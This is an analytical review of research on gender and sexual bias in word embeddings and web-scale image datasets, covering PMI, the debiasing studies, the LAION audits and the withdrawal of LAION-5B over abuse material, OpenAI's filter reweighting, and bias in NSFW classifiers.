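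The counts also give an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval, provided that x makes up only a small share of the text around the gender words:

bias ± 1.96 × √(1/n(A) + 1/n(B))

Here n(A) and n(B) are the number of times x occurs near female and male words. In an invented example, a word occurs 40 times in a million positions near female words and 20 times in two million positions near male words. The ratio of the two rates is 4, and its logarithm is 1.39. The interval around the logarithm runs from 0.85 to 1.92, so the true ratio probably lies between 2.3 and 6.8. This interval is wider for rarer words.

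PMI captures real associations about as well as embeddings do. Its scores for occupations correlated at 0.69 with the percentage of women in each job, compared with 0.71 for both GloVe and word2vec trained on the same text. In the shuffling study, Valentini and colleagues found that PMI scores did not clearly depend on word frequency, though they leaned slightly male in every frequency band, even in shuffled text.

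If Common Crawl behaves like Wikipedia, much of the decline from 77 to 55 per cent is probably an effect of word frequency. The masculine default would still be real, since "he" is more than three times as common as "she" in Wikipedia, but a simple word count shows this more directly than an embedding does.

PMI has its own weakness because it measures only direct co-occurrence. It would detect that "webcam" often appears within ten words of "girl", but not that the two words share other neighbours.

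### Could frequency explain the sexual clusters?

Neither frequency study used the Common Crawl vectors that produced the clusters. Caliskan and colleagues did, however, publish counts of gendered words among the 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 most frequent. Subtracting each total from the next gives separate bands:

| Frequency rank in GloVe | Words leaning female | Large female effect (d above 0.8) | Large male effect |
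|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 22.6% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 36.4% | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 46.1% | 12.0% | 14.6% |

Caliskan and colleagues do not give the words' ranks, but the same counts allow a rough estimate of how far down the vocabulary each list of 1,000 words goes. Among the 10,000 most frequent words, 1,229 pass the female threshold of 0.5 and 2,686 pass the male one. If these words are spread evenly within each frequency band, the threshold alone would bring the men's list to 1,000 words by about rank 4,000 and the women's by about rank 8,300. With the stricter p-value limit, the men's list would end near rank 8,500 and the women's near rank 13,000.

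Apart from the difference in cutoff, frequency could have put obscene words on the women's list more directly. GloVe may place less common words closer to the rarer gender words, which are mostly female. A word in the third frequency band is nearly twice as likely to have a large female effect as a word in the second.

But the influence of frequency looks too weak to explain the clusters on its own. Even in the third band, most words lean male, and large male effects still outnumber large female ones. If only frequency mattered, sexual words would be divided between the two lists, with rather more on the men's, but the men's list has hardly any. This comparison is not entirely fair, since a sexual word ranked between 8,500 and 13,000 could qualify only for the women's list, but many words in the clusters are probably more common than that.

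Frequency is an even poorer explanation of why obscene words are grouped with "girl" and "teen". The k-means clustering used the full vectors, not the gender scores. If frequency had dominated those vectors, "girl" should have been grouped with other very common words, such as "woman", rather than with slurs that are much rarer in ordinary English. The contrast between the two Reddit forums is also evidence against frequency, since a pure frequency effect would probably have appeared in both.

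### Tests that would settle it

The simplest test would match each sexual word with several non-sexual words of nearly the same frequency rank and the same capitalisation. If the sexual words scored clearly more female than their matches, frequency could not explain the difference. The test requires only the published vectors and their frequency ranks.

A second test would calculate PMI for the sexual words from the text used to train the vectors. The better-documented GloVe vectors of 2025 may make this possible. No published study appears to have run either test on the sexual clusters.

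*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) controlled for word frequency when studying a different gender pattern. It compared the gender associations of about 40,000 words with human ratings of how concrete each word is. Across 12 language models, abstract words leaned male, with an average correlation of −0.085 between masculinity and concreteness. This association is weak, but frequency does not explain it, since the estimate was −0.091 after controlling for frequency and the pattern held within each fifth of the frequency range. The same design would suit a test of whether frequency explains the results for sexual words.

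Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, examined a related distortion. In many embeddings the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation dominate cosine similarity. Ono and colleagues rescaled each space so that the vectors varied equally in all directions, then repeated ten standard association tests on seven models. The result gained or lost statistical significance in 22 of the 70 combinations of test and model.

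GloVe was fairly robust, with a change in only one of the ten tests, a race test whose d fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The association of male names with career and female names with family barely changed, from 1.72 to 1.63. Earlier research found that the dominant directions of an embedding partly encode word frequency, so this is indirect evidence that a strong gender association in GloVe can survive a correction for word frequency. However, Ono and colleagues used a smaller GloVe model and did not test sexual words.

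Rare words also have less certain positions, because the program has fewer examples to place them with. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) introduces GloVe-V, a method for calculating uncertainty intervals for bias scores based on GloVe vectors. For the less common slurs, these intervals would show which scores are too imprecise to interpret, but they would not remove a systematic shift caused by frequency.

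### Why deleting a direction does not delete the association

If the sexual association is real, one response is to remove it from the vectors. The best-known method of this kind, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, targets gender. It estimates a gender direction from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he". It then subtracts the part of each supposedly neutral word's vector that lies along that direction, so that "nurse", for example, is no closer to "she" than to "he".

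Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined an embedding treated in this way. They took the 500 words that had leaned most female before the treatment and the 500 that had leaned most male, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used K-means to sort the words' treated vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender lean with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before the treatment and about 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was still 85.6 per cent with a second method, which confines gender to one number in each vector during training.

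They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words from the first embedding. It predicted the original gender of 4,000 other words with 89 per cent accuracy.

The debiasing fails because it changes how close words are to "she" and "he" but barely changes most other distances between words. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which also leaned female before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is one way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

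The estimated gender direction also depends partly on how common the words chosen to define it are. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) retrained GloVe after duplicating sentences that contained "boy". The length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for "man" and "woman". They then removed a component they linked to frequency before removing the gender direction. Compared with removing the gender direction alone, this lowered clustering accuracy on their largest set of words from 68.1 to 59.5 per cent for GloVe and from 79.8 to 56.7 per cent for word2vec.

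That is close to guessing, but the clustering test favours the method because Wang and colleagues chose which component to remove by checking which removal most reduced clustering accuracy. By another measure much of the bias remained, since the career and family test on GloVe still gave a d of 1.53, down from 1.81. The clustering accuracies they found after the ordinary treatment were well below Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5 per cent, so that figure should not be treated as the fixed result of that treatment.

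None of these experiments tried to remove a sexual association, but the same difficulty would probably arise. Removing the gender direction could make "webcam" equally close to "girl" and "boy" while leaving it among pornographic terms. The method doesn't remove gender from words that are gendered by definition, such as "girl", which would probably also keep most of its sexual neighbours.

Removing a "sexual direction" as well might stop a test that uses that direction from detecting the link, but words that had shared pornographic contexts would still tend to be close together in the embedding. A more thorough removal would make the embedding less useful for filtering pornography, which requires distinguishing sexual words from others. Removing pornographic pages from the training text would address the cause more directly, but it requires access to the text and a reliable way to recognise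 those pages.

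## The 2021 audit of the LAION-400M dataset

Caliskan and colleagues based their warning about CLIP partly on an audit of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 414 million captioned web images. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) reported in that audit, *Multimodal datasets*, that searching the dataset for many everyday words for women returned pornography.

LAION-400M is an open imitation of the unreleased data that OpenAI used to train CLIP, and CLIP models trained on it perform nearly as well as OpenAI's. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that one such model scored 62.9 per cent on a standard object-recognition test, compared with 63.3 per cent for OpenAI's model of the same size. The audit applies directly to models trained on LAION-400M, but only indirectly to OpenAI's.

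### Building the dataset

LAION, a largely volunteer group, announced LAION-400M in August 2021. Schuhmann wrote in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (2021) that the largest open datasets until then held around 10 million image-text pairs, far fewer than OpenAI had used for CLIP.

The volunteers started from Common Crawl, the archive that also supplied the text for GloVe. Their programs went through records of pages from 2014 to 2021 and collected every image that had alt text. Alt text is mainly meant for software to read aloud to people who cannot see the image. Search engines use it too, so many websites fill it with popular search words, whether or not those words describe the image. Pornographic sites have a commercial reason to do this.

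The programs discarded any pair with fewer than five characters of alt text or an image file smaller than 5 kilobytes. They also removed duplicate pairs with the same address and text, but a picture that appeared at several addresses could remain in the dataset more than once.

The main filtering step used CLIP. A program computed CLIP's vectors for each image and its alt text, and dropped the pair if their cosine similarity was below 0.3. The LAION team chose this threshold after trying several values and judging by eye how well the texts fitted the images. Schuhmann writes that 0.28 and 0.29 often seemed acceptable too.

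The dataset's NSFW classifier also relied on CLIP. For each image, a program found the two closest matches in a list of category words, some sexual and some neutral, such as "landscape". It tagged the image "NSFW" if both matches were sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was and "UNLIKELY" if neither was. It then deleted images tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" that seemed to involve children or animals, because they might be illegal. Other pornography stayed in the dataset, and users who did not want it could filter it out by tag.

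Schuhmann also reports a hand check of 3,456 samples. Twelve were sexual, and the classifier flagged only four of them, which suggests that a user who removed every flagged image would have kept most of the pornography. It also flagged 73 harmless images. Schuhmann concluded that sexual images, at less than 1 per cent of the total, were too few to be an issue. Their share of the sample was 0.35 per cent, which across 414 million pairs would be about 1.4 million images. Because the sample contained only twelve sexual images, the plausible range is 0.7 to 2.5 million.

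### Searches for ordinary words

LAION published a search page with the dataset, and users soon complained that harmless queries returned pornographic and violent pictures. Birhane and colleagues searched it on 12 September 2021 using words with no sexual meaning. They tried everyday words for women, terms for female relatives in several languages, names of nationalities and ethnic groups, and adjectives of size. All of these returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some showed sexual violence, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities.

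The paper's appendix contains blurred screenshots for about a dozen of these queries. It does not include the share of pornographic results for each query or the number of other words the researchers tried. These records therefore do not fully support their statement that even the weakest link to womanhood returned pornography. Several of the nationality words do not refer to women, which suggests that ethnic labels alone can lead to pornography. The word "Asian" in GloVe's sexual clusters may be a similar case.

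The search page may have caused some of these results. It uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the query into a vector, then displays the images whose vectors are closest, without searching the captions. A word could therefore bring up pornography because LAION-400M pairs it with pornographic images, or because CLIP places it near such images whatever their captions. The results also can't be used to estimate how common pornography is in the dataset. A page of results shows a tiny fraction of the 414 million images, and a million sexual images would be more than enough to fill it if CLIP ranked them slightly ahead of the rest.

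If CLIP was the cause, the searches are an early example of the link that Caliskan and colleagues feared, which is most likely to appear in one-word queries. But the searches included no counts or matching set of words for men, so they are closer to an alarming demonstration than a measurement.

### Sexual terms in the captions

Birhane and colleagues raised the doubt about the search page themselves and addressed it with a count that did not use the page. They downloaded the captions and image addresses for the whole dataset and selected every caption containing "Desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), "Nun" or "Latina". They then checked whether each selected caption or its image address contained any of seven terms they treated as signs of sexual content. The last three columns of the table give LAION's own tags for the rows that contained at least one of these terms.

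| Word | Captions with the word | With a listed term | Tagged "UNLIKELY" | Tagged "UNSURE" | Tagged "NSFW" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 9,327 | 2,291 | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 1,623 | 863 | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 4,013 | 5,724 | 918 |

The count does not depend on how CLIP ranks images, so these numbers cannot be an effect of the search page. The count still depends partly on CLIP, however, because CLIP was used to select the pairs in the dataset.

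The list of terms is a bigger problem because it includes "hot" and "adult", which have many innocent uses. For example, a shop's listing for an adult nun costume would count as sexual. It is also unclear from the paper whether a term had to match a whole word. If partial matches counted, "hot" would match "photo", which is common in image URLs. The search for "Desi" probably did require whole words, because "design" would otherwise have produced far more than 34,516 matches, but the check for sexual terms may have worked differently.

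LAION's classifier tagged only 5 per cent of the matching rows as "NSFW" and 59 per cent as "UNLIKELY". Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier is unreliable. LAION's own check supports this view, since the classifier missed eight of twelve sexual images. However, some of the disagreement could come from false matches in the word search, such as a nun costume, which the classifier would be right to tag as "UNLIKELY". Finding out how much would require looking at a sample of the images.

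The same table allows a stricter count, which includes only captions that contain a listed term and whose image LAION's classifier tagged "UNSURE" or "NSFW". These make up 17.6 per cent of the captions with "Latina", 7.1 per cent of those with "Desi" and 6.8 per cent of those with "Nun". "Desi" drops from first place to about the same level as "Nun", which suggests that its original figure contained many false matches, or that the classifier did especially badly on the "Desi" images.

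The audit gives no rate for ordinary captions, but a rough one can be calculated from LAION's hand check, where the classifier flagged 77 of the 3,456 images, or 2.2 per cent. This probably includes "UNSURE" tags, because *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of all images were tagged "NSFW". Even on the stricter count, "Nun" and "Desi" are about three times as likely as an average caption to accompany a flagged image, and "Latina" about eight times as likely. Those ratios are probably too low, since the 2.2 per cent includes images whose captions contain no sexual term. An overbroad list of terms therefore does not explain the result for these three words.

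The count is much weaker evidence about women in general. Birhane and colleagues chose the three words by hand after seeing troubling search results, so these are likely to be among the worse cases. "Desi" applies to men as much as to women. The researchers also searched the page for a few male terms, but they did not count sexual terms in the captions for any of them. They could have compared "Latina" with "Latino", or "Nun" with "monk", using the files they had already downloaded. Without such a comparison, the count cannot show that captions sexualise women more than men. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* later supplied gender labels for the people in the images, allowing broader comparisons.

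Birhane and colleagues also write that family words such as "mom", "sister" and "daughter" are frequent in the captions of explicit images. This would match the GloVe result, where "Mom" fell into a sexual cluster, but they give no numbers, and their list also includes "daddy". They also claim that most images with alt text that can be collected from the web are pornographic. That is hard to believe, because LAION found twelve pornographic images in a check of 3,456, unless the filtering had already removed nearly all of them.

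The audit also found harmless images with sexual or offensive captions, including ordinary photographs of schoolgirls. A filter that checks only images would keep these, and one that checks only captions would keep pornography with an innocent caption. Birhane and colleagues therefore recommend checking both together, as the makers of an earlier dataset, Conceptual Captions, had done. The image checks for that dataset, which included a pornography detector, removed more than 65 per cent of the candidates.

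### The case against CLIP as a filter

Using CLIP to select training data could strengthen an association that CLIP has already learned. Hypothetically, the web might contain 1,000 innocent images and 100 pornographic ones with the word "girl" in their captions. If CLIP has learned to connect the word with pornography, it might keep 20 per cent of the pornographic pairs but only 10 per cent of the innocent ones. The filtered data would then contain 20 pornographic pairs and 100 innocent ones, raising the pornographic share from 9 to 17 per cent. A new CLIP model trained on these pairs would learn a stronger link than exists on the web.

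Birhane and colleagues illustrate the danger of filtering by CLIP similarity with two captions they wrote for a well-known photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption describing a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while the one describing a photograph of a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag scored 0.31. LAION's filter, which removed pairs scoring below 0.3, would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one.

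The other example is Barack Obama's official portrait. A caption describing him as a former president scored below 0.3, while one repeating the false claim that he was born in Kenya and held office illegally scored above 0.3.

Two examples are enough to show that a score above 0.3 does not guarantee a fair or accurate caption. They cannot show how often the filter makes such errors, or whether its errors favour captions that demean women. Birhane and colleagues reply that what matters is how easy the examples were to produce, but they do not say how many captions they tried, which weakens their argument.

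The astronaut captions also differ in more than one word. The housewife version mentions a smile and an orange suit, both visible in the picture, and these details alone could raise its score. A cleaner test would put "astronaut" and "housewife" into otherwise identical sentences, and repeat this for many photographs of women and men. The Obama captions have a similar problem, since "Kenya" may help CLIP identify which president the picture shows.

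The paper has firmer evidence that LAION's cutoff of 0.3 is too crude. OpenAI's own demonstration of CLIP pairs sample pictures with sensible descriptions, and several of the correct pairs score below 0.3, so LAION's filter would have discarded them. This evidence is not about gender, but it shows that the filter removes good captions as well as bad ones.

A later large-scale test had mixed results. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied a CLIP filter to another web dataset. Captions with words for Asian or Latin American people passed more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men. But only 11 of 211 sexually explicit captions passed, compared with 30 per cent of all pairs, which is the opposite of the assumption in the invented example. An earlier filter had already removed much of the explicit text from that dataset, so the 211 captions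 may not be typical.

Birhane and colleagues also point out that OpenAI did not intend CLIP to be used this way. OpenAI's documentation described the model as a research tool and ruled out all deployed uses, because the results varied so much with the categories a user chose. Whether filtering a research dataset counts as deployment is debatable, but the warning about untested uses clearly applied, because LAION used CLIP to identify pornographic content with a list of categories that LAION's own check showed to work badly.

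### Scale and the cost of cleaning

LAION-400M belongs to a trend that Birhane and colleagues sum up as "scale beats noise" and trace to ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP. Jia, Yang and colleagues trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion images with alt text (*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, 2021). They dropped most of the cleaning steps used for Conceptual Captions and argued that the dataset's size made up for its errors. ALIGN matched or beat CLIP on the usual tests of finding the right image for a caption and the right caption for an image.

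A larger dataset reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a pattern that runs through the whole web. If a few pictures of dogs have the caption "cat", the many correct captions outweigh them. But suppose that 30 per cent of the captions with a certain word belong to pornographic images. The share in a sample of 100 such captions will typically be off by four or five percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about half a point, so more data only makes the model's estimate of that 30 per cent more precise. Tests of matching and object recognition would not reveal the problem, since a model can do well on them and still link the word with pornography.

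ALIGN is an imperfect example of the attitude that Birhane and colleagues criticise, because Jia and colleagues removed pornographic images before training, even though they relaxed most other checks. LAION kept legal pornography in its dataset and tagged it.

Cost is part of the reason for such choices. LAION's fundraising page estimated that every $5,000 would add at least a billion pairs, so 414 million would cost about $2,000. Checking that many images by hand, at one per second for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take one person more than 57 years. Birhane and colleagues compare LAION-400M with ImageNet, which came out in 2009 and has fewer than 15 million images. ImageNet's makers took until 2019 to recommend removing some 2,700 offensive or unsuitable categories of people, and other researchers kept using the full version after that.

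Automatic filters are cheaper, but their mistakes add up at this scale. If illegal images made up just 0.1 per cent of a dataset of a billion, it would contain a million of them. Stricter filters, however, can remove harmless material by or about minorities. Birhane and colleagues ask whether an organisation should release a dataset that it cannot clean. They acknowledge that if the answer is no, only the largest companies could afford to build one.

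The three researchers and the colleagues who helped them also describe nausea, headaches and distress from sorting through the images. They worked alone, away from their offices, so that nobody else would have to see the material. Such harm limits the evidence that audits can provide. The most useful addition to their count of words would have been a person's judgement of a few hundred matching images, but that is the work that harms auditors. Hong and colleagues decided not to open images whose sexual captions mentioned young girls.

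### Consent and licensing

The people pictured in LAION-400M did not agree to be included, and most will never know they are in it. Birhane and colleagues consider this most serious when an image records a sexual assault or was published without the subject's permission. They add that even images from the commercial pornography industry may involve coercion.

LAION distributes the web addresses and captions of images, and each user downloads the images separately. If a woman gets a website to remove a photograph of her, later users of the dataset will not get it from that address. Anyone who downloaded it earlier still has it, and she has no way to find out who they are.

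LAION released its list of image addresses and captions under a Creative Commons licence that permits almost any use, including commercial use, and stated that the images remained under their own copyright. Birhane and colleagues object that this leaves users to deal with the legal problems. They suggest that the dataset may breach European copyright and data protection law, but do not argue the point in detail. They propose a licence limited to non-commercial research, which would give auditors time to study the data before companies built products on it.

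### The case for openness

LAION's makers argue that without open datasets there would be only secret ones. Companies were already training models on web images that nobody else could examine. In Schuhmann and colleagues' view, outsiders cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to its training data if the data are secret. With an open dataset and a search tool, anyone can look for problems, and people can check whether it links to their own photographs. The original announcement included a warning that the data were uncurated, contained disturbing material and were unsuitable for real-world products.

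Schuhmann and colleagues responded to the audit when they released a larger dataset, LAION-5B, in 2022. They say the findings prompted them to improve the tagging of sexual and other inappropriate content. They accept that CLIP sometimes scores a malicious caption above a harmless one, and that filtering with CLIP may worsen its existing biases. They recommended the data for academic use only and offered a form for requesting the removal of links.

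The basic approach did not change. CLIP still selected the image-text pairs, with a lower similarity threshold of 0.28 for English, and potentially offensive but legal images stayed in the dataset with tags. The stated reason for keeping them was to encourage research on how to clean such data. That is a reasonable aim for a research collection, but keeping the images relies on every user reading the warnings and using the tags to filter. The removal form also leaves it to the people in the pictures to request removal, and they would first have to find out that the dataset exists.

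Like LAION, Birhane and colleagues value openness. They praise the release for giving outsiders a first look at data of this kind, and they oppose withdrawing it. Withdrawal often achieves little because copies continue to circulate. Three image datasets that their makers had retracted still appeared in hundreds of later papers. LAION temporarily took LAION-400M offline in December 2023, after researchers found suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

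OpenAI's 400 million pairs could not be audited in the same way, so LAION was criticised for problems that could go unseen in a closed dataset. Birhane and colleagues consider it almost certain that company datasets have the same faults, and they urge companies to allow outside audits. Their one piece of evidence about CLIP is indirect, and comes from a tool OpenAI had published that displays what each unit (one of the many numbers computed inside the image encoder) responds to. In one version of CLIP, one unit responds most strongly to sexual pictures, and the text that best matches it is also sexual. CLIP is very unlikely to have developed such a unit unless its training data contained sexual material, but we cannot tell from the unit how much there was, or whether its captions used words such as "girl" and "mom".

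## Larger and filtered datasets after LAION-400M

Dataset makers could respond to the pornography and abuse in LAION-400M by collecting more data, hoping that billions of ordinary image-text pairs would dilute the harmful ones, or by automatically filtering out the harmful pairs before training. Later studies tested both approaches and found that filters can also remove many harmless images of women.

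### Hateful captions in LAION-2B-en

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared the captions in LAION-400M with those in LAION-2B-en, a set of more than 2 billion pairs that forms the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They ran these through pysentimiento, a free program trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be hateful, to target specific people and to be aggressive. A caption failed if any score was above 0.5.

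In LAION-400M, 0.298 per cent of the captions failed (95 per cent confidence interval 0.292 to 0.304), compared with 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en (0.341 to 0.347). The intervals do not overlap, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the difference. The paper's headline figure, an increase of nearly 12 per cent, is cautious because it compares the lower bound for LAION-2B-en with the upper bound for LAION-400M. The estimates themselves differ by 15 per cent. In absolute terms the increase is small, about one extra failure in every 2,200 captions.

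Still, the harmful captions were not diluted. Their share rose slightly, and their estimated number rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

It is less clear that size caused the increase. A larger dataset has a different share of harmful captions only if the added material differs from the old. LAION used a looser CLIP threshold for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the result. They also suggest that the larger dataset may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. Separating these explanations would require datasets of several sizes built with the same filter.

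The detector's scores are also open to doubt. One of the paper's two examples of a high score is a headline claiming that President Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroy American jobs. It scored 0.90 for hatefulness, though many readers would call it partisan rather than hateful. So few captions fail that if pysentimiento wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, these mistakes would make up about a third of all the failures in LAION-400M. Birhane and colleagues say they know of no research on how the program's accuracy varies across topics or varieties of English, and they recommend repeating the study with other detectors.

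The bigger limitation for studying sexual associations is that pysentimiento analyses only the captions, so it would not flag a pornographic picture captioned "girl". The scores also combine racism with misogyny, so they do not show how many captions concern women.

Birhane and colleagues compared the caption scores with LAION's own scores for the images. LAION-5B came with a new NSFW classifier, which rates each image from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and LAION suggested 0.5 as the cutoff. Among images at or above the cutoff, 6.3 per cent had a probably hateful caption, about 26 times the rate of 0.24 per cent among those below it. But images at or above the cutoff make up only a few per cent of the dataset, so more than half of the probably hateful captions belong to images below it. Some of these captions describe sexual violence against women but accompany an inoffensive picture. Birhane and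 colleagues recommend filtering text and images together, as the 2021 audit had done.

### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which researches online abuse, reported that LAION-5B included images of child sexual abuse. Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse* counts 3,226 suspected images. Outside organisations confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The group's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, states that the researchers did not view the images and that they reported the links to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada.

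LAION (2023) responded on 19 December by temporarily taking its datasets offline. It said that the datasets contain only links and that it had filtered them for illegal material before release. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, thought the filtering had not been enough. In PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), he argues that a scrape of the entire internet should have been limited to research, if it was made at all, and that releasing it openly required far more rigorous checks.

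The Stanford report also recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel reported that by September 2024 the company Runway had removed one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a revised dataset of 5.5 billion pairs, after removing 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, including 1,008 that the Stanford group had confirmed. LAION regards 2,236 as an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead, and cites the figure to rebut claims that there were many thousands. The limit applies only to material that its partner organisations knew about by July 2024, so it excludes any abuse images that nobody had yet reported.

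LAION also complained that it learned of the Stanford findings from journalists, one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner. It does not affect the main finding, which LAION accepts, that its filters had let illegal material through. LAION now advises anyone building a web dataset to work with child-protection organisations, because automatic filters alone are not reliable enough.

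Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, which differ in how much legal pornography they keep. The "research" version leaves out 65 million of the original pairs, or 1.1 per cent, and still contains much sexual material. The "research-safe" version leaves out 176 million, or 3.0 per cent, which LAION says removes most of the sexual images. Users must state their affiliation and accept that the data may contain explicit content before downloading either version. The removals and access conditions do not affect older copies of the dataset or models already trained on them.

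### How a filter for sexual images removes women

A filter that is good at removing pornography can still skew a dataset's gender balance. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 harmless images of women and 1,000 of men, an NSFW classifier might wrongly flag 4 per cent of the images of women and 1 per cent of the images of men. Deleting the flagged images would turn an even split into 960 images of women and 990 of men.

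The same imbalance can arise even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 images of women and 20 of the 1,000 images of men really are sexual. A perfect classifier would leave 900 images of women and 980 of men.

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, the image generator it released in 2022. Its engineers trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images among hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. They set the classifiers to catch nearly everything objectionable and accepted many false alarms, because it is easier to add data later than to remove what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

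To see the effect of filtering, the engineers trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended. But it produced almost only men when asked for pictures of "a ceo", whereas the unfiltered version produced a smaller majority of men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14 per cent and that of "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI suggests that the original data may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may be biased against images of women. The word counts cannot distinguish between these causes, because a caption with "woman" is removed whether its image was pornographic or a harmless portrait.

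The changes in the counts also seem too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common, falls of 14 and 6 per cent would reduce the share of "woman" from 50 to 47.8 per cent. Perhaps the filters removed a larger proportion of women from business settings than from the data as a whole, or perhaps the generator exaggerates whichever group is in the majority. OpenAI does not say how many men and women appeared in the generated images, so it is hard to judge how large the change was.

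OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving the remaining images different weights in training. The engineers took equally large samples of the unfiltered and filtered data, and trained another classifier to guess which sample an image came from. They then gave each image in the filtered data this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each remaining one counts four times.

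In the first invented example, women make up 50 per cent of the unfiltered images but only 960 of the 1,950 that remain, or 49.2 per cent. If the classifier recognised only gender, each image of a woman would get a weight of 0.5/0.492, or about 1.016, and each of the 990 images of men about 0.985. The two groups would then have equal total weights of 975.

The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. If it learned exactly what the filter removes, it would give the largest weights to whatever most resembles pornography. The engineers therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, so that it would learn only broad categories.

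After the reweighting, one of the words "woman" and "man" was 1 per cent less frequent than in the unfiltered data and the other was 1 per cent more frequent. The fall was probably in "woman" and the rise in "man", but OpenAI's text switches the two words at this point. The reweighting therefore nearly removed the difference in word frequency, but it cannot restore deleted images. If a filter deleted every photograph of women swimming, reweighting would increase the share of other photographs of women, but the data would still contain none of women swimming.

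According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. The stated aims were to enlarge the training set and reduce bias against generating women.

### Errors on harmless photographs

OpenAI did not publish its classifiers' error rates for women and men. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured these rates for three classifiers that other developers have used. The first is the classifier that LAION supplied with LAION-5B. The second is the safety checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compares an image's CLIP vector with the vectors of 17 undisclosed concepts. The third is a conventional image classifier that the makers of RedCaps, another web dataset, used as a filter.

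They tested the classifiers on harmless photographs, so every flag was a mistake. Most of the comparison used 11,106 images from Conceptual Captions, of which 4,037 showed only women and 7,069 only men. They repeated the test on 11,628 pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and added a control set of 11,685 pictures without people.

All three classifiers wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The gap was largest for LAION's classifier on Conceptual Captions, at 17.9 percentage points. This classifier flagged only one picture in the control set, but 7.5 per cent of the harmless pictures in Conceptual Captions. If the 7.5 per cent figure covers the same pictures as the gender comparison, the classifier flagged about 19 per cent of the pictures of women and 1 per cent of those of men, a much wider gap than in the invented example.

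Most of the flagged pictures that Leu and colleagues inspected showed women doing ordinary things, such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera, though some flagged pictures may have been revealing, since Conceptual Captions comes from the open web. Few men's pictures were flagged, and many of those men had features that people associate with femininity. The researchers also found that women's faces were among the parts of pictures that contributed most to wrong flags. The classifiers made more mistakes on younger people and on people with lighter skin. These patterns suggest that the classifiers learned to treat signs of femininity as signs of pornography, which could happen if the pornographic images used to train them mostly showed women.

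The gap was smaller on MSCOCO, so the error rate depends heavily on the kind of picture. Leu and colleagues also lacked a suitable set of sexual images to test how much pornography each classifier misses, and a classifier that flags few women may flag few images of any kind.

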